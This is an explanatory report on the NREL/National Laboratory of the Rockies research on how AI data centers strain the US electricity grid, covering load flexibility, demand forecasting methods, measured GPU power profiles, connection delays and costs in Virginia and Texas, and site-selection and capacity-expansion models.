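# NREL research on AI data centers and the electricity grid

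## The laboratory and the problem it is studying

The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) is a U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) research laboratory in Golden, Colorado. It became known for its work on solar and wind power and on integrating them into the electricity grid. In recent years its researchers have turned to a new kind of grid customer, data centers, which are buildings full of servers that run internet services and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. They study where data centers could connect to the grid, what utilities would have to build to serve them, and whether they could run in ways that put less strain on the grid.

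### History, funding and the new name

In 1974, after the 1973 oil crisis, President Gerald Ford signed a law establishing the laboratory as the Solar Energy Research Institute. According to Inside Climate News' *‘Renewable’ No More*, it took the name NREL in 1991, when the George H. W. Bush administration also made it a national laboratory.

On December 1, 2025, the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) renamed NREL the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), with immediate effect. In the announcement, *Energy Department Renames NREL “National Lab of the Rockies”* (2025), Assistant Secretary Audrey Robertson said the government was "no longer picking and choosing energy sources" and wanted research that would lower costs and help meet fast-growing demand. DOE told Inside Climate News that the change reflected a focus on "energy addition", while a laboratory spokesman had no information about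 changes to programs or staff. Bill Ritter, a former Democratic governor of Colorado, thought it reasonable to worry that the government was giving up the laboratory's lead in renewable energy research. The laboratory's November 2025 white paper on data centers has the old name, and its web pages from February 2026 onward have the new one.

The federal government owns the laboratory and contracts out its operation, currently to a partnership between MRIGlobal and Battelle, two nonprofit research organizations. The National Laboratory of the Rockies reports a staff of nearly 3,400, including postdocs and interns. The U.S. Department of Energy's (DOE) Office of Critical Minerals and Energy Innovation oversees the laboratory's work and provides most of its funding. In a March 2026 notice, *THIS IS A REQUEST FOR INFORMATION (RFI) ONLY*, DOE gave the annual budget as about $1 billion and asked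 which organizations might compete for the operating contract, which expires on September 30, 2028.

DOE's request for fiscal year 2027 would cut the laboratory's funding by about $264 million, or 52%, according to PV Tech's *US DOE proposes 52% cut to National Laboratory of the Rockies funding* (2026). Those figures imply a base of about $508 million, so the request evidently covers only part of the $1 billion budget. Some of the money would go to a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, according to pv magazine's *Trump DOE proposes 52% budget cut for National Laboratory of the Rockies* (2026), and as of April 2026 Congress had not yet decided on the proposal. E&E News' *How Chris Wright is remaking the national labs* reported that an earlier request sought a cut from $687 million to $300 million. The laboratory laid off 114 people in May 2025 and another 134 in early 2026.

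### Why data centers strain the grid

Forecasts of data-center growth may be in units of energy or power. Energy is the amount of electricity used over a period, and utilities total it for a year in terawatt-hours (TWh). Power is the rate at which a customer draws energy at a given moment, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). A data center that draws 100 MW for all 8,760 hours of the year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, or about 0.88 TWh. The United States uses roughly 4,000 TWh a year, an average draw of about 457 GW.

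Utilities, however, have to build plants and lines for the highest hour of the year, the peak, rather than for the average, because electricity must be produced at the moment someone uses it, apart from what batteries and reservoirs can store. One customer drawing 100 MW around the clock and another drawing 400 MW for six hours a day use the same energy, but the second needs equipment four times as large. Data centers are mostly like the first customer. *Integrating Data Centers and Grid Technologies At Scale* (Baggu, 2026), a set of workshop slides from the laboratory, gives 100 to 500 MW for a large "hyperscale" site, comparable to a mid-sized town, and notes that such sites typically run day and night. A steady load spreads the cost of equipment over many hours, but it also draws nearly its full power on the hottest afternoon or the coldest morning, when other demand is highest.

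Power plants generate electricity, and the high-voltage transmission network carries it over long distances. The distribution network starts at substations, where transformers lower the voltage, and continues along local lines, called feeders, to homes and businesses. A region can have enough generation but no room on the line to a particular site, or room on the line but too little generation. Small data centers near their users connect to the distribution network, while the biggest generally need a transmission connection. Lavin (2025), in *Large Load Management and Grid Planning*, slides for an NREL webinar, notes that common definitions of a "large load" start at around 50 to 100 MW. Large loads also include factories, mines, truck depots and hydrogen plants.

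The present growth in demand is hard to accommodate partly because utilities had little reason to expand the system as a whole while consumption was flat. Lavin reports that annual US consumption stayed near 4,000 TWh for about 20 years. Much of the equipment is also old. Lavin cites an NREL finding that about 55% of the distribution transformers in service are more than 33 years old and approaching the end of their lives. O'Neil (2025) reports in *Powering Data*, a feature on the laboratory's website, that demand from data centers tripled in a decade and doubled in the last two years of that decade. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, another DOE laboratory, estimates that data centers could use 11.8% of US electricity by 2030.

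Nobody knows how much of the expected growth will arrive. Lavin compared forecasts and found that for just the next few years the uncertainty exceeds 10% of annual consumption. Ten percent is 400 TWh, a constant draw of about 46 GW, which is what 90 to 460 hyperscale sites of the sizes Baggu gives would use at full power. A utility that builds too little risks shortages. If it builds for customers who never come, its existing customers may have to pay for the idle plants. Lavin considers this at least plausible where data centers take much less time to plan and build than generation and transmission do.

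### Three kinds of flexibility

How much a utility must build depends partly on whether a data center always needs all of its power from the grid. A data center that can sometimes draw less is called "flexible", but the term covers several abilities that work on very different timescales, and equipment that provides one may not help with another.

Curtailment means that a data center draws less power from the grid for a period of hours while supply is short, typically on a few extreme days a year. It can postpone computing work or switch to on-site batteries or generators, and the effect on the grid is the same either way. If a 100 MW site can reliably drop to 50 MW for four hours, planners can count on it drawing only 50 MW at the peak, as long as the peak lasts no longer than four hours.

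Smoothing takes place within milliseconds to seconds. When thousands of chips train an AI model together, they tend to compute and pause in step, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls with them. Baggu warns that this rapid stopping and starting strains turbines mechanically and shortens their lives. A battery with fast electronics can absorb the swings so that the generators supply a nearly constant load. Smoothing takes far less energy than curtailment. A 50 MW swing that lasts one second comes to about 14 kilowatt-hours, whereas replacing 50 MW for four hours takes 200,000 kilowatt-hours. A battery sized only for smoothing would therefore run out almost at once during curtailment.

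Ride-through means staying connected to the grid during a brief voltage disturbance, often shorter than a second, such as one that follows a lightning strike on a line. A data center's protective equipment may respond to the disturbance by disconnecting from the grid and switching to backup power. This protects the servers but suddenly removes a large load from the grid. If many sites disconnect at once, generators produce more power than is being used, and frequency and voltage rise. The grid operator therefore wants data centers to keep drawing power during these disturbances, whereas curtailment requires them to draw less.

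NREL's tests with companies also address these two problems separately. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Could New Kind of Data Center Give Back to the Grid* covers a data-center design from the company Verrus that is chiefly meant to provide relief at peak hours. McDermott-Murphy (2026), in *Could a New Kind of Power Supply Help Make Data Centers Grid-Friendly?*, describes a backup power supply from ON.energy meant for smoothing and ride-through. A good result in one of these tests is therefore not evidence about the other problem.

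### Planning, scheduling and fast response

The research as a whole is also organized by time. Decisions about the grid span 15 orders of magnitude in time, according to Barrows (2025), in *Large Load Management and Grid Planning*, a slide deck that shares its title and much of its material with Lavin's. Fifteen orders of magnitude is about the ratio of 30 years to a microsecond. Electronic switches and protective relays are at the short end of the scale, and the planning of power plants and transmission lines is at the long end. Barrows adds three features of data centers to this scale: the time it takes to develop one, the scheduling of computing, and oscillations that depend on the algorithm the machines are running. Lavin groups the same scale into planning, scheduling and response, and asks a question about each.

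Planners need to know when and where large loads might be built, and NREL uses two types of model to study this. Siting models use maps to exclude land where construction is impossible or forbidden, then describe the remaining land by features that developers care about, such as the distance to a substation or to long-haul fiber-optic cable. ReEDS, the Regional Energy Deployment System, takes a demand forecast and computes the least-cost combination of generation, storage and transmission that would meet it, from the present to 2050 or beyond. It is open-source, so outsiders can check or replace its assumptions. A ReEDS result shows what a given amount of data-center growth would require, but it is not evidence that the growth will happen, because the model takes demand as an assumption.

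Scheduling means deciding how to operate an existing power system over hours and days. Operators decide which plants will run tomorrow, and they could in principle decide together with data centers when flexible computing should run. NREL's scheduling model, Sienna, is also open-source and simulates power system operation in much finer time steps than a planning model can practically use. Baggu lists an open-source simulation framework of this type among the laboratory's tools for data centers, to be used for reliability, stability and energy scheduling.

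Lavin's last question is whether the system stays reliable and stable if a large load disconnects. Such events last seconds or less, and much depends on how particular devices behave, which manufacturers' specifications may not fully reveal. NREL therefore tests hardware on ARIES (Advanced Research on Integrated Energy Systems), a platform that connects real equipment to simulated equipment at scales from a few kilowatts up to 20 MW. Researchers can use it to test how a battery or backup supply responds to an artificial grid fault without putting customers at risk. In May 2026 the laboratory added Agora, a test bed specifically for large loads.

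The tools do not match the stages neatly. Curtailment happens in daily operation, but ReEDS also has to represent it, because a load that cuts its consumption at peak demand changes which plants are worth building. Data are also a weak point at all three stages. Lavin shows two weeks of readings from March 2020 for one large data center in the western United States. The load is fairly flat, staying between 39 and 47 MW, though jumps of several megawatts are quite common. Lavin adds that such data are scarce. Readings from a 2020 site may also be a poor guide to one that trains AI models today.

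### From efficient buildings to large loads

NREL's older work on data centers dealt with what happens inside the building. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Chip-to-Grid Data Center Initiative* still draws on that work, referring to a DOE guide to energy-efficient data-center design and to COOLERCHIPS, a federal research program on more efficient cooling. The laboratory also studied electrification, the switch from fuels to electricity in vehicles and industrial processes. Lavin's list of large loads still reflects that research, including school buses and hydrogen electrolyzers along with data centers. The siting exclusions for data centers are adapted from ones NREL had prepared for renewable energy.

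Attention had clearly moved to the grid by 2025, though it is hard to say exactly when the shift began. That April, an executive order directed federal agencies to ensure the country could reliably meet demand from data centers and manufacturing. According to Baggu, NREL gave DOE the data and models to simulate every generator and major transmission line in the country, in time for a 90-day deadline. In June, the laboratory devoted its annual partner forum to data centers and announced a Chip-to-Grid Consortium, which invited companies to work on computing and energy supply together. The laboratory was renamed half a year later, so the new name cannot have started the shift, though both fit the administration's interest in meeting growing demand.

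The July 2025 slides by Lavin and Barrows mostly describe prototypes and planned work. An NREL fact sheet from November 2025 already lists grid-planning projects in Utah and in Loudoun County, Virginia, which is part of the world's largest concentration of data centers. By June 2026, Baggu could present completed hardware tests.

### The proposal for NREL's own land

In April 2025 DOE also named NREL's land as one of 16 federal sites where private companies might build AI data centers with their own power plants, to begin operating by the end of 2027. The plan built on an order from the last days of the Biden administration. The NREL site is the Flatirons Campus near Boulder, where the laboratory keeps its wind technology center and the large-scale equipment of ARIES. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright was considering a commercial arrangement in which the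 developer would pay rent, let the laboratory use some of the computing capacity, or both. Wright also wanted developers to build about 10% more generation than they needed, so that each project would add to the supply on the grid.

In July 2025 DOE chose four sites to go forward, and NREL's was not one of them. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) lists Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina, and leaves open the possibility of more. The department's mid-2026 page, *Powering America’s AI Future*, indicates that DOE is still evaluating its land. The page describes a project at Portsmouth, Ohio, with 10 GW of new generation, but does not mention the Colorado site. DOE appears to have neither approved nor dropped the NREL proposal. Since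 no developer has been publicly chosen, a start by the end of 2027 looks very unlikely.

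## Forecasting how much power data centers will use

Utilities forecast demand from homes and ordinary businesses with well-established statistical methods. Those methods work poorly for data centers, because one project can use as much power as a town, and its developer may never build it. Forecasters therefore start from something they can count, such as planned projects, chip shipments or requests to connect to the grid, and their choice greatly affects the forecast.

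### NREL's probabilistic method

NREL's method for projecting near-term power use starts from planned projects. Chernyakhovskiy (2026) outlines it in *Load Forecasting for a Structurally Uncertain Grid*, a set of slides for a June workshop of the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), an association of grid specialists. The method uses a commercial database of data centers from the company Baxtel and separates two uncertainties: whether a developer will finish a project, and how much power the finished site will draw.

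For the first, NREL gives each project a probability of completion: 100% for sites already operating, 95% for those under construction and 50% for those only planned. For the second, it uses three parameters. Utilization is the average power drawn by the computing equipment divided by its rated power, the maximum in the manufacturer's specifications. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the energy use of the whole facility, including cooling, divided by that of the computing equipment. The peak-to-average ratio converts average power into peak power. The last row of the table, which is not from the slides, is the product of these three parameters.

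| Parameter | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| PUE | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Peak-to-average ratio | 1 | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| Product | 0.44 | 1.05 | 2.11 |

The slides give no formula, so the following example is an illustration of how the parts might fit together rather than a calculation by NREL. Suppose a region has 200 MW of data centers operating, 300 MW under construction and 1,000 MW planned. The expected capacity is

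200 × 1.00 + 300 × 0.95 + 1,000 × 0.50 = 985 MW.

If the listed capacity covers only computing equipment, the most likely values give an average draw of 985 × 0.7 × 1.3, or about 896 MW, and a peak of about 1,030 MW. If the listed capacity already includes cooling, leaving out PUE avoids counting the cooling twice and gives a peak of about 790 MW. The peak ranges from 433 MW with every parameter at its low value to 2,074 MW, nearly five times as much, with every parameter at its high value. This range does not include uncertainty about which projects developers will finish.

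The highest of these figures is hardly possible. With a utilization of 0.9 and a peak-to-average ratio of 1.3, the computing equipment would run at 117% of its rated power during the peak. Cooling could account for the excess only if the site's PUE, already poor at 1.8 on average, rose to about 2.1 in that hour. A site that is nearly always busy has little room for a higher peak, so a model should not draw utilization and the peak-to-average ratio independently. Three-point ranges like these commonly describe a triangular distribution, from which a computer samples many combinations, but Chernyakhovskiy does not specify the distribution or any link between the parameters.

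The 50% completion rate for planned projects matters even more, because those projects make up half of the expected capacity in the example. Chernyakhovskiy labels the completion rates "assumed" and cites no record of past projects to support them. At 25%, the expected capacity would fall to 735 MW, and at 75% it would rise to 1,235 MW. Using a single rate also gives a project with land, permits and a customer the same chance of completion as one that has only been announced.

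It is also unclear whether NREL treats projects as independent of each other. Suppose the 1,000 MW consists of ten projects of 100 MW. If each has its own 50% chance of completion, developers will complete between 300 and 700 MW about 89% of the time. But if all ten depend on the same thing, such as continued investment in AI, developers will complete either all 1,000 MW or none of it. The expected value is 500 MW in both cases, but the risk to a utility differs greatly. Shortages of chips or transformers affect many projects at once, so treating the projects as independent would make the forecast look more certain than it is.

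As an example, Chernyakhovskiy's slides chart the range of data-center peak demand in Texas by 2035, but they don't state the values. Chernyakhovskiy concludes that data centers can change a projection by a factor of two to ten within the same planning horizon, and calls for projections by county or smaller area, since planners cannot tell from a state total which lines will be overloaded.

### Measuring how AI workloads draw power

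The utilization and peak-to-average values should come from measurements, but large operators rarely publish any. In their April 2026 paper *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues therefore took measurements on Kestrel, NREL's own research computer. Its AI section has 156 servers, each with two conventional processors and four Nvidia H100 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Together, the GPUs and conventional processors in one server should draw 3.52 kW at full power. The researchers recorded these processors' power draw every 0.1 seconds during model training, fine-tuning (adapting a trained model to a new task) and inference (running a model to answer users' requests).

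The researchers fine-tuned the language model Llama-2 70B on 2 to 16 servers. Power climbed for about three minutes while the model loaded, then fluctuated rapidly as the GPUs alternated between computing and exchanging data. Training the image generator Stable Diffusion produced larger swings, particularly when training was paused to generate test images. On 16 servers, power ranged from about 12 to 48 kW, or 21% to 85% of the rated total.

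In both workloads, the standard deviation of power rose in proportion to the number of servers. If the servers had fluctuated independently, going from 1 to 16 would have increased it only fourfold. The proportional increase means that the power use of servers working on one job rises and falls together, so adding servers does not smooth out the total. The measurements stopped at 16 servers and cannot show whether the pattern continues in commercial training runs, which use thousands.

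Power use followed a different pattern during inference. Vercellino and colleagues ran Llama-3 70B on a single server and sent it requests for computer code and conversation. Power rose quickly with the number of requests and then leveled off. When they sent requests continuously for three minutes at 25 per second, power settled near 2.8 kW, about 80% of the rated power, with occasional sudden drops. Beyond that rate, extra requests mainly lengthened the wait for an answer.

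The researchers used these recordings to estimate the power use of a whole building with a simulation called DIPLOEE. It generates a year of jobs or requests, assigns them to servers and adds up the servers' power use minute by minute. One simulated site has 10 MW of equipment for training and fine-tuning, with job patterns adapted from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The other has 1 MW for inference, with traffic patterns from Microsoft. The seasonal variation came from Kestrel's records. Neither simulation includes cooling.

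| Servers busy, on average | Training site: average power | Training site: peak-to-average | Inference site: average power | Inference site: peak-to-average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.38 MW | 2.56 | 0.26 MW | 1.79 |
| 40% | 3.56 MW | 2.06 | 0.39 MW | 2.04 |
| 60% | 4.74 MW | 1.54 | 0.53 MW | 1.52 |
| 80% | 5.91 MW | 1.24 | 0.66 MW | 1.21 |

The training site never drew more than about 73% of its rated power, and the inference site never more than 80%, even with every server occupied. Vercellino and colleagues suggest that developers might be able to install smaller transformers and other supporting equipment. Generalizing from these two sites would be risky, however. Their paper cites measurements by Patel and colleagues in cloud data centers, where training peaks came within about 3% of the maximum. Kestrel's GPUs also reached 696 of their 700 watts in a stress test, so the hardware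 can draw close to its rated power under a heavy enough workload.

The simulations also allow a check on NREL's forecasting parameters. Vercellino and colleagues define utilization as the share of servers that are busy, but forecasting power use requires the power drawn as a share of rated power. By that measure, the simulated sites average only 24% to 66%, below the 70% that Chernyakhovskiy's slides use as the most likely value. Their peak-to-average ratios exceed the slides' range of 1 to 1.3 unless 80% of the servers are busy. The lower averages and higher ratios largely cancel in estimates of peak load. The slides' most likely values give a peak computing load of 0.7 × 1.15, or about 80% of rated power, close to the simulated maximum. Annual energy use depends only on the average, so the slides' values would give a higher total than the simulations.

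At 80% average use, three-quarters of the jobs at the training site had to wait, with an average wait of more than six hours, and the inference site could not process about 15% of its requests. A company whose customers expect answers within seconds would probably buy more servers and leave them partly idle.

These results come from one research computer, one generation of GPU and a few models that were no longer new in 2026. The simulations assume that a commercial site's users behave like those in the borrowed records. They also run in one-minute steps, so they cannot show how far second-by-second swings in separate jobs' power use cancel out across a building, which designers of smoothing equipment need to know. However, NREL has published the measurements, so others can test different assumptions. Chernyakhovskiy names hourly load profiles as the next step for the forecasts and cites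 this dataset as a source, but warns that it covers only computing equipment.

### Counting chips and counting projects

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) counts equipment rather than buildings. Its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), the June update to its 2024 report, starts from market researchers' data on how many servers and AI chips manufacturers ship. It estimates how many remain in service, multiplies by the average power of each type, adds storage and networking equipment, and multiplies the total by PUE. *Powering Intelligence* (Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a brief from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), instead adds up operating and announced capacity by state, much as NREL does. Its scenarios assume different success rates for projects under construction, in advanced planning and in early planning,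 which NREL groups into a single "planned" stage.

| Forecast | Starting point | US data-center electricity use | Share of US total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBNL, 2024 report | Equipment shipments | 325–580 TWh in 2028 | 6.7–12.0% |
| Smith and colleagues (LBNL, 2026) | Equipment shipments | 649 TWh in 2030 (range 521–843) | 11.8% (range 9.5–15.3%) |
| Blanford and colleagues (EPRI, 2026) | Projects by state | About 380–790 TWh in 2030 | 9–17% |

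According to *Large Load Literature Review* (Srinivasan and Frick, 2025), the 2024 report estimated that data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the national total. The update estimates 192 TWh for 2024, at the low end of the earlier report's projected range for that year. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to lower reported GPU shipments and to new assumptions about inference. Their 2028 estimate of 464 TWh is still near the middle of the earlier range.

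EPRI and LBNL reach broadly similar figures from different evidence, which is more persuasive than two forecasts based on the same list of projects, though only EPRI counts cryptocurrency mining. In early 2025, the International Energy Agency used a method much like LBNL's but projected only about 430 TWh for 2030. Smith and colleagues see this gap as a sign that the projections depend heavily on the shipment forecasts.

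Those forecasts are quite unstable. Smith and colleagues found that recent projections of the number of AI chips shipped in 2030 were as much as half the earlier ones. Projected revenue had risen over the same period because manufacturers are selling fewer but more powerful chips. Their central case assigns every specialized non-GPU AI chip in the data to the United States, although some go abroad. A scenario with 15% fewer AI chips gives 578 TWh.

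Inference has an even larger effect. LBNL assumes that by 2030 inference servers will work at 20% of their computing capacity on average and draw 20% of rated power when idle. If a working server drew its full rated power, its average would be

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 20% = 36% of rated power.

Raising both assumptions to 30% gives 51%, and the same change in LBNL's model raises the national total from 649 to 782 TWh. Some industry experts suggested the idle figure could reach 50% in data centers that must respond quickly, while a chip company's hardware architect supported 20%. Kestrel's processors drew about 12% of rated power when idle, but that measurement excludes fans and other parts of the server. NREL's most likely utilization of 70% seems high compared with LBNL's assumptions for inference, but not for training servers, which LBNL assumes are 80% utilized. NREL's most likely PUE of 1.3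 is also well above LBNL's estimate of about 1.14 for facilities serving AI equipment.

LBNL's 11.8% is based on a forecast of total US consumption from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, in which electricity use outside data centers grows by 24% from 2024 to 2030. If that other use stayed flat, the same 649 TWh would be about 14% of the total. LBNL does not model limits on grid power, so it estimates what the expected chips would use if they could all get electricity, not whether the grid can connect them in time.

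### Connection requests and the Texas forecast

Utilities and grid operators have to forecast demand for particular places, and they start with what customers request. Those requests can greatly increase a forecast, as they did for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state. According to Reuters' *ERCOT sees surge in power demand by 2030s amid data center growth* (2026), ERCOT's preliminary base forecast has peak demand rising from about 98 GW in 2026 to 111 GW in 2032. Adding the medium and large customers reported by transmission companies raises the 2032 peak to 368 GW, more than four times the record of 85.5 GW at the time ERCOT published the forecast. State lawmakers had told ERCOT to include the utilities' figures, and Utility Dive reported that ERCOT officials warned from the start that they might seek revisions.

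Most of the requests are at a very early stage. ERCOT (2026) counted about 446 GW of large-load applications in its April monthly report. Nobody had yet submitted any studies for 321 GW of these, and only 5.9 GW of the total was observed to be drawing power. Applying NREL's 50% weight to the applications not yet approved to draw power would still give about 218 GW of expected load. Weighting cannot correct a list with too many speculative projects, so NREL's results depend heavily on how well Baxtel separates them from real ones.

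Duplicate requests are one reason such lists grow. A developer who wants to build one 300 MW data center may apply to three utilities and choose whichever can supply power first. The three utilities' forecasts then include a total of 900 MW. Weighting each request at 50% still leaves 450 MW for a 300 MW project. Real projects can inflate a forecast too, because customers request spare capacity and take years to fill their buildings. LBNL estimates that data centers use around 50% of their connection capacity on average, although it calls the evidence thin. At that rate, its figure of 649 TWh a year corresponds to 148 GW of connections but an average draw of 74 GW.

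ERCOT considered two corrections in its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026). The first was to check how many of the computing customers expected by March 2026 had actually started drawing power, and to apply that success rate to the rest. NREL's 50% lacks this sort of evidence. ERCOT preferred the second, which was to use only the loads that qualify for "Batch Zero", a joint study of many connection requests. In August, Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT to verify data-center projects before advancing them, and ERCOT warned in its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) that this would delay the adjusted forecast. News reports already give much lower figures than 368 GW. Cobler (2026), in *ERCOT*, reports a doubling of demand by 2032, and DiGangi (2026), in *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs*, gives 154 GW by 2035.

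### The dispute over inflated forecasts

The same concern applies nationally. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), a report from the consultancy Grid Strategies, adds up the forecasts that utilities and grid operators file with federal regulators. The combined forecast was for summer peak demand to grow by 166 GW from 2025 to 2030, with data centers adding about 90 GW of that. The investment bank TD Cowen used chip shipments to project only 65 GW of data center growth. Wilson and colleagues concluded that the utilities' forecast was probably about 25 GW too high.

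LBNL's newer figures support that conclusion. Growth from 192 TWh in 2024 to 649 TWh in 2030 would add about 52 GW of average demand. Dominion, the main utility in Virginia's data-center region, reported that its large data centers averaged 82% of their peak in 2024. At that ratio, peak demand would rise by about 64 GW. A 90 GW rise would require roughly 843 TWh in 2030, the top of LBNL's range. The comparison is rough because it covers six years rather than five and assumes that all sites peak together.

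Srinivasan and Frick also summarize a 2025 study in which London Economics argues that these forecasts are almost inherently biased upward. It cites duplicate requests, as well as shortages of chips and grid equipment that would hold back real projects.

Forecasts could nevertheless prove too low. In 2022, utilities expected the national peak to grow by 18 GW by 2025, but in 2025 they put that growth at 25 GW. EPRI's latest projections for 2030 are about 60% higher than those it made in 2024. The utilities' total also omits some demand. PacifiCorp, a utility in the western states, leaves out new data centers that it expects to supply their own power, and PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Virginia, was considering adjustments that could add as much as 27 GW to its 2030 forecast. PJM's filed forecast already had its peak growing by about 30 GW, to 184 GW.

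A later forecast may be higher only because it includes more speculative requests, so an upward revision does not prove that the earlier forecast was too low. The 2022 comparison is better evidence because the period had nearly ended, but it covers all customers and only a few years. Unfiltered requests are probably much higher than what developers will build by 2030, but growth will probably still be much faster than utilities were used to. LBNL's lowest case is 521 TWh, almost three times 2024 consumption.

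ESIG recommends that every forecast state five things: the share of projects that developers complete, the share of the requested power that those projects use, when demand starts, how quickly it builds up, and how it varies over time. NREL's slides cover the first two and represent the last only as a peak-to-average ratio. They give no rule for estimating when a site's demand will start or how many years it will take to build up, although a planner needs both to decide when a new line must be ready.

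### What NREL borrows from others

NREL contributes local projections and measured power profiles, but its researchers take national totals from other sources. Vercellino and colleagues cite LBNL's 2024 report for the figure that data centers used 176 TWh in 2023. They cite the same report and a DOE summary for the projection that this use could double or triple by 2028. An NREL document that repeats these figures is therefore not independent evidence for them.

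Wilson and colleagues point out that DOE's 2024 National Transmission Planning Study, for which NREL did much of the modeling, did not include this growth. Even so, the study indicated a need for about 5,000 miles of new high-capacity transmission lines a year.

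## Where data centers can connect and what must be built

### Delays and costs in Virginia

A developer with land, money and customers may still wait years for power, because grid construction takes much longer than building a data center. According to the Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, a hyperscale site takes 18 to 24 months to build, while a high-voltage transmission upgrade often takes 7 to 10 years. US generation projects that came online in 2025 had waited a median of five years, according to Fortune (2026).

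The NREL white paper *Considerations for Distributed Edge Data Centers and Use of Building Loads* (Garg, Booten and colleagues, 2025) reports that feeder and substation upgrades can take 1 to 10 years and that data centers in Virginia have faced delays of up to 7 years. The paper covers edge data centers, which are small sites near users that connect to the distribution network. It cites one trade-press article for both figures. A republished copy of that article, BeBeez's *US data centers face grid bottlenecks as regional operators delay upgrades* (2025), includes the 7-year figure but not the 1-to-10-year range.

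The seven-year figure probably came from Dominion. According to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Dominion Power Hookups* (2024), the utility added one to three years to a process that had taken three to four, for a total of roughly four to seven. The longer wait applied only to data centers above 100 MW that Dominion had not already evaluated. Edge data centers draw 20 MW at most, so the figure is poor evidence of how long a feeder upgrade takes.

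Garg and colleagues also write that Virginia customers are already paying an extra $276 a year because of data centers, citing the New York Times. But according to Slashdot's summary of that article, *Big Tech's AI Data Centers Are Driving Up Electricity Bills for Everyone* (2025), regulators estimated that residents could pay this much by 2030. The estimate probably comes from JLARC, the audit commission of Virginia's legislature, which projected an increase of $23 a month in 2030, or $276 a year.

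JLARC's projection is in 2024 dollars for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. It assumes that utilities meet all the expected demand while complying with the state's clean-energy law, which JLARC considered very difficult. With half the demand growth, the projected increase is $7 a month, or $84 a year. JLARC also found that data centers were paying their full cost of service at the time. In the year to May 2025, Virginia's average residential price rose from 14.95 to 15.41 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Axios' *Virginia's electricity costs rise amid data center boom* (2025). That increase, from all causes, adds about $55 a year to the same household's bill.

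The $276 is therefore a projection that assumes high growth, not a current charge. It also excludes distribution costs, the costs that edge data centers would be most likely to raise.

### Choosing sites

NREL researchers are looking for places where the grid could accept large loads quickly. In July 2025, Lavin presented a model with four stages. The first uses about 40 map layers to exclude unusable land, including wetlands, floodplains, airports, roads, land above 9,000 feet and a 3.7 km zone around missile silos. It then estimates how many megawatts of data centers would fit on the remaining land. Lavin had not yet decided on the exact thresholds or how to treat zoning.

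The second stage describes each cell on a map by the features that matter to developers. Lavin's approximate ranking starts with existing data-center markets and population, followed by power infrastructure, fiber, land and labor costs, and environmental conditions. The third stage selects sites by weighting these features. Quick access to power might get the most weight for an AI training site, and nearby markets for a cloud site. Power system models then estimate how the selected sites would affect the electricity grid.

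In July 2025 the site selection was only a prototype, and Lavin labeled its map "Conceptual Only!" The prototype kept cells above the 80th percentile on each of four measures: the number of power plants within 20 km, the number of fiber nodes within 20 km, and the lengths of fiber line and of gas pipeline within 10 km. Infrastructure tends to cluster, so more cells would pass than the 0.16% (0.2⁴) expected if the measures were unrelated. A larger problem is that a count of nearby plants does not measure spare power. A cell in northern Virginia could pass on all four measures and still face Dominion's wait.

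NREL has since released a working open-source tool, reVeal. According to the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *reVeal documentation*, the tool describes each grid cell, converts every feature to a scale from 0 to 1, and combines the results using weights the user chooses. The following scores are invented to show how much the weights matter. "Power-weighted" gives 60% of the weight to power and 20% each to fiber and cost, while "fiber-weighted" gives 60% to fiber and 20% each to power and cost.

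| Cell | Power | Fiber | Cost | Power-weighted score | Fiber-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Finally, reVeal distributes projected large-load growth across the cells according to their scores and any limits the user sets. The user also supplies the projection, so reVeal can show where 50 GW of data centers might go but can't predict whether that much will be built. Lavin mentions a more advanced method, which is to train a model on the locations of existing data centers. That would replace chosen weights with ones estimated from developers' past decisions, though those decisions may be a poor guide now that power is scarcer.

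A good score also doesn't mean that the local grid has room. In Chernyakhovskiy's June slides, the National Laboratory of the Rockies (2026) lists transmission headroom as a separate line of work from reVeal. The laboratory is still developing a broader tool for weighing the trade-offs between sites, according to the abstract of its *Data Centers Gap Analysis* (2026).

### What very fast growth would require

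A well-connected site is of little use if the region lacks generation. S&P Global estimates that the US has about 70 GW of spare generating capacity in the tightest hours, and expects requests for about 85 GW of new data centers by 2030. Serving those data centers reliably would take about 100 GW, and much of the spare capacity is outside the regions that need it.

NREL uses ReEDS, its model of future power plants and lines, to work out what utilities would build in response. In simplified form, the model minimizes

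total cost = Σ (capital cost × capacity + running cost × generation),

summed over all technologies, while meeting demand in every modeled period and obeying policy limits. Suppose one plant costs $60,000 per MW a year to own and $60 per MWh to run, and another costs $120,000 and $35. The second is cheaper if it runs for more than 60,000 / 25 = 2,400 hours a year. Data centers that draw power all year therefore favor plants with low running costs, while occasional peaks favor plants that are cheap to build.

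Lavin compared a baseline with a high data-center case based on a forecast by S&P Global. By 2030, the high case has more wind, solar, four-hour batteries and gas plants of both main types than the baseline. The additional electricity comes from new and existing plants, and some of it comes from coal.

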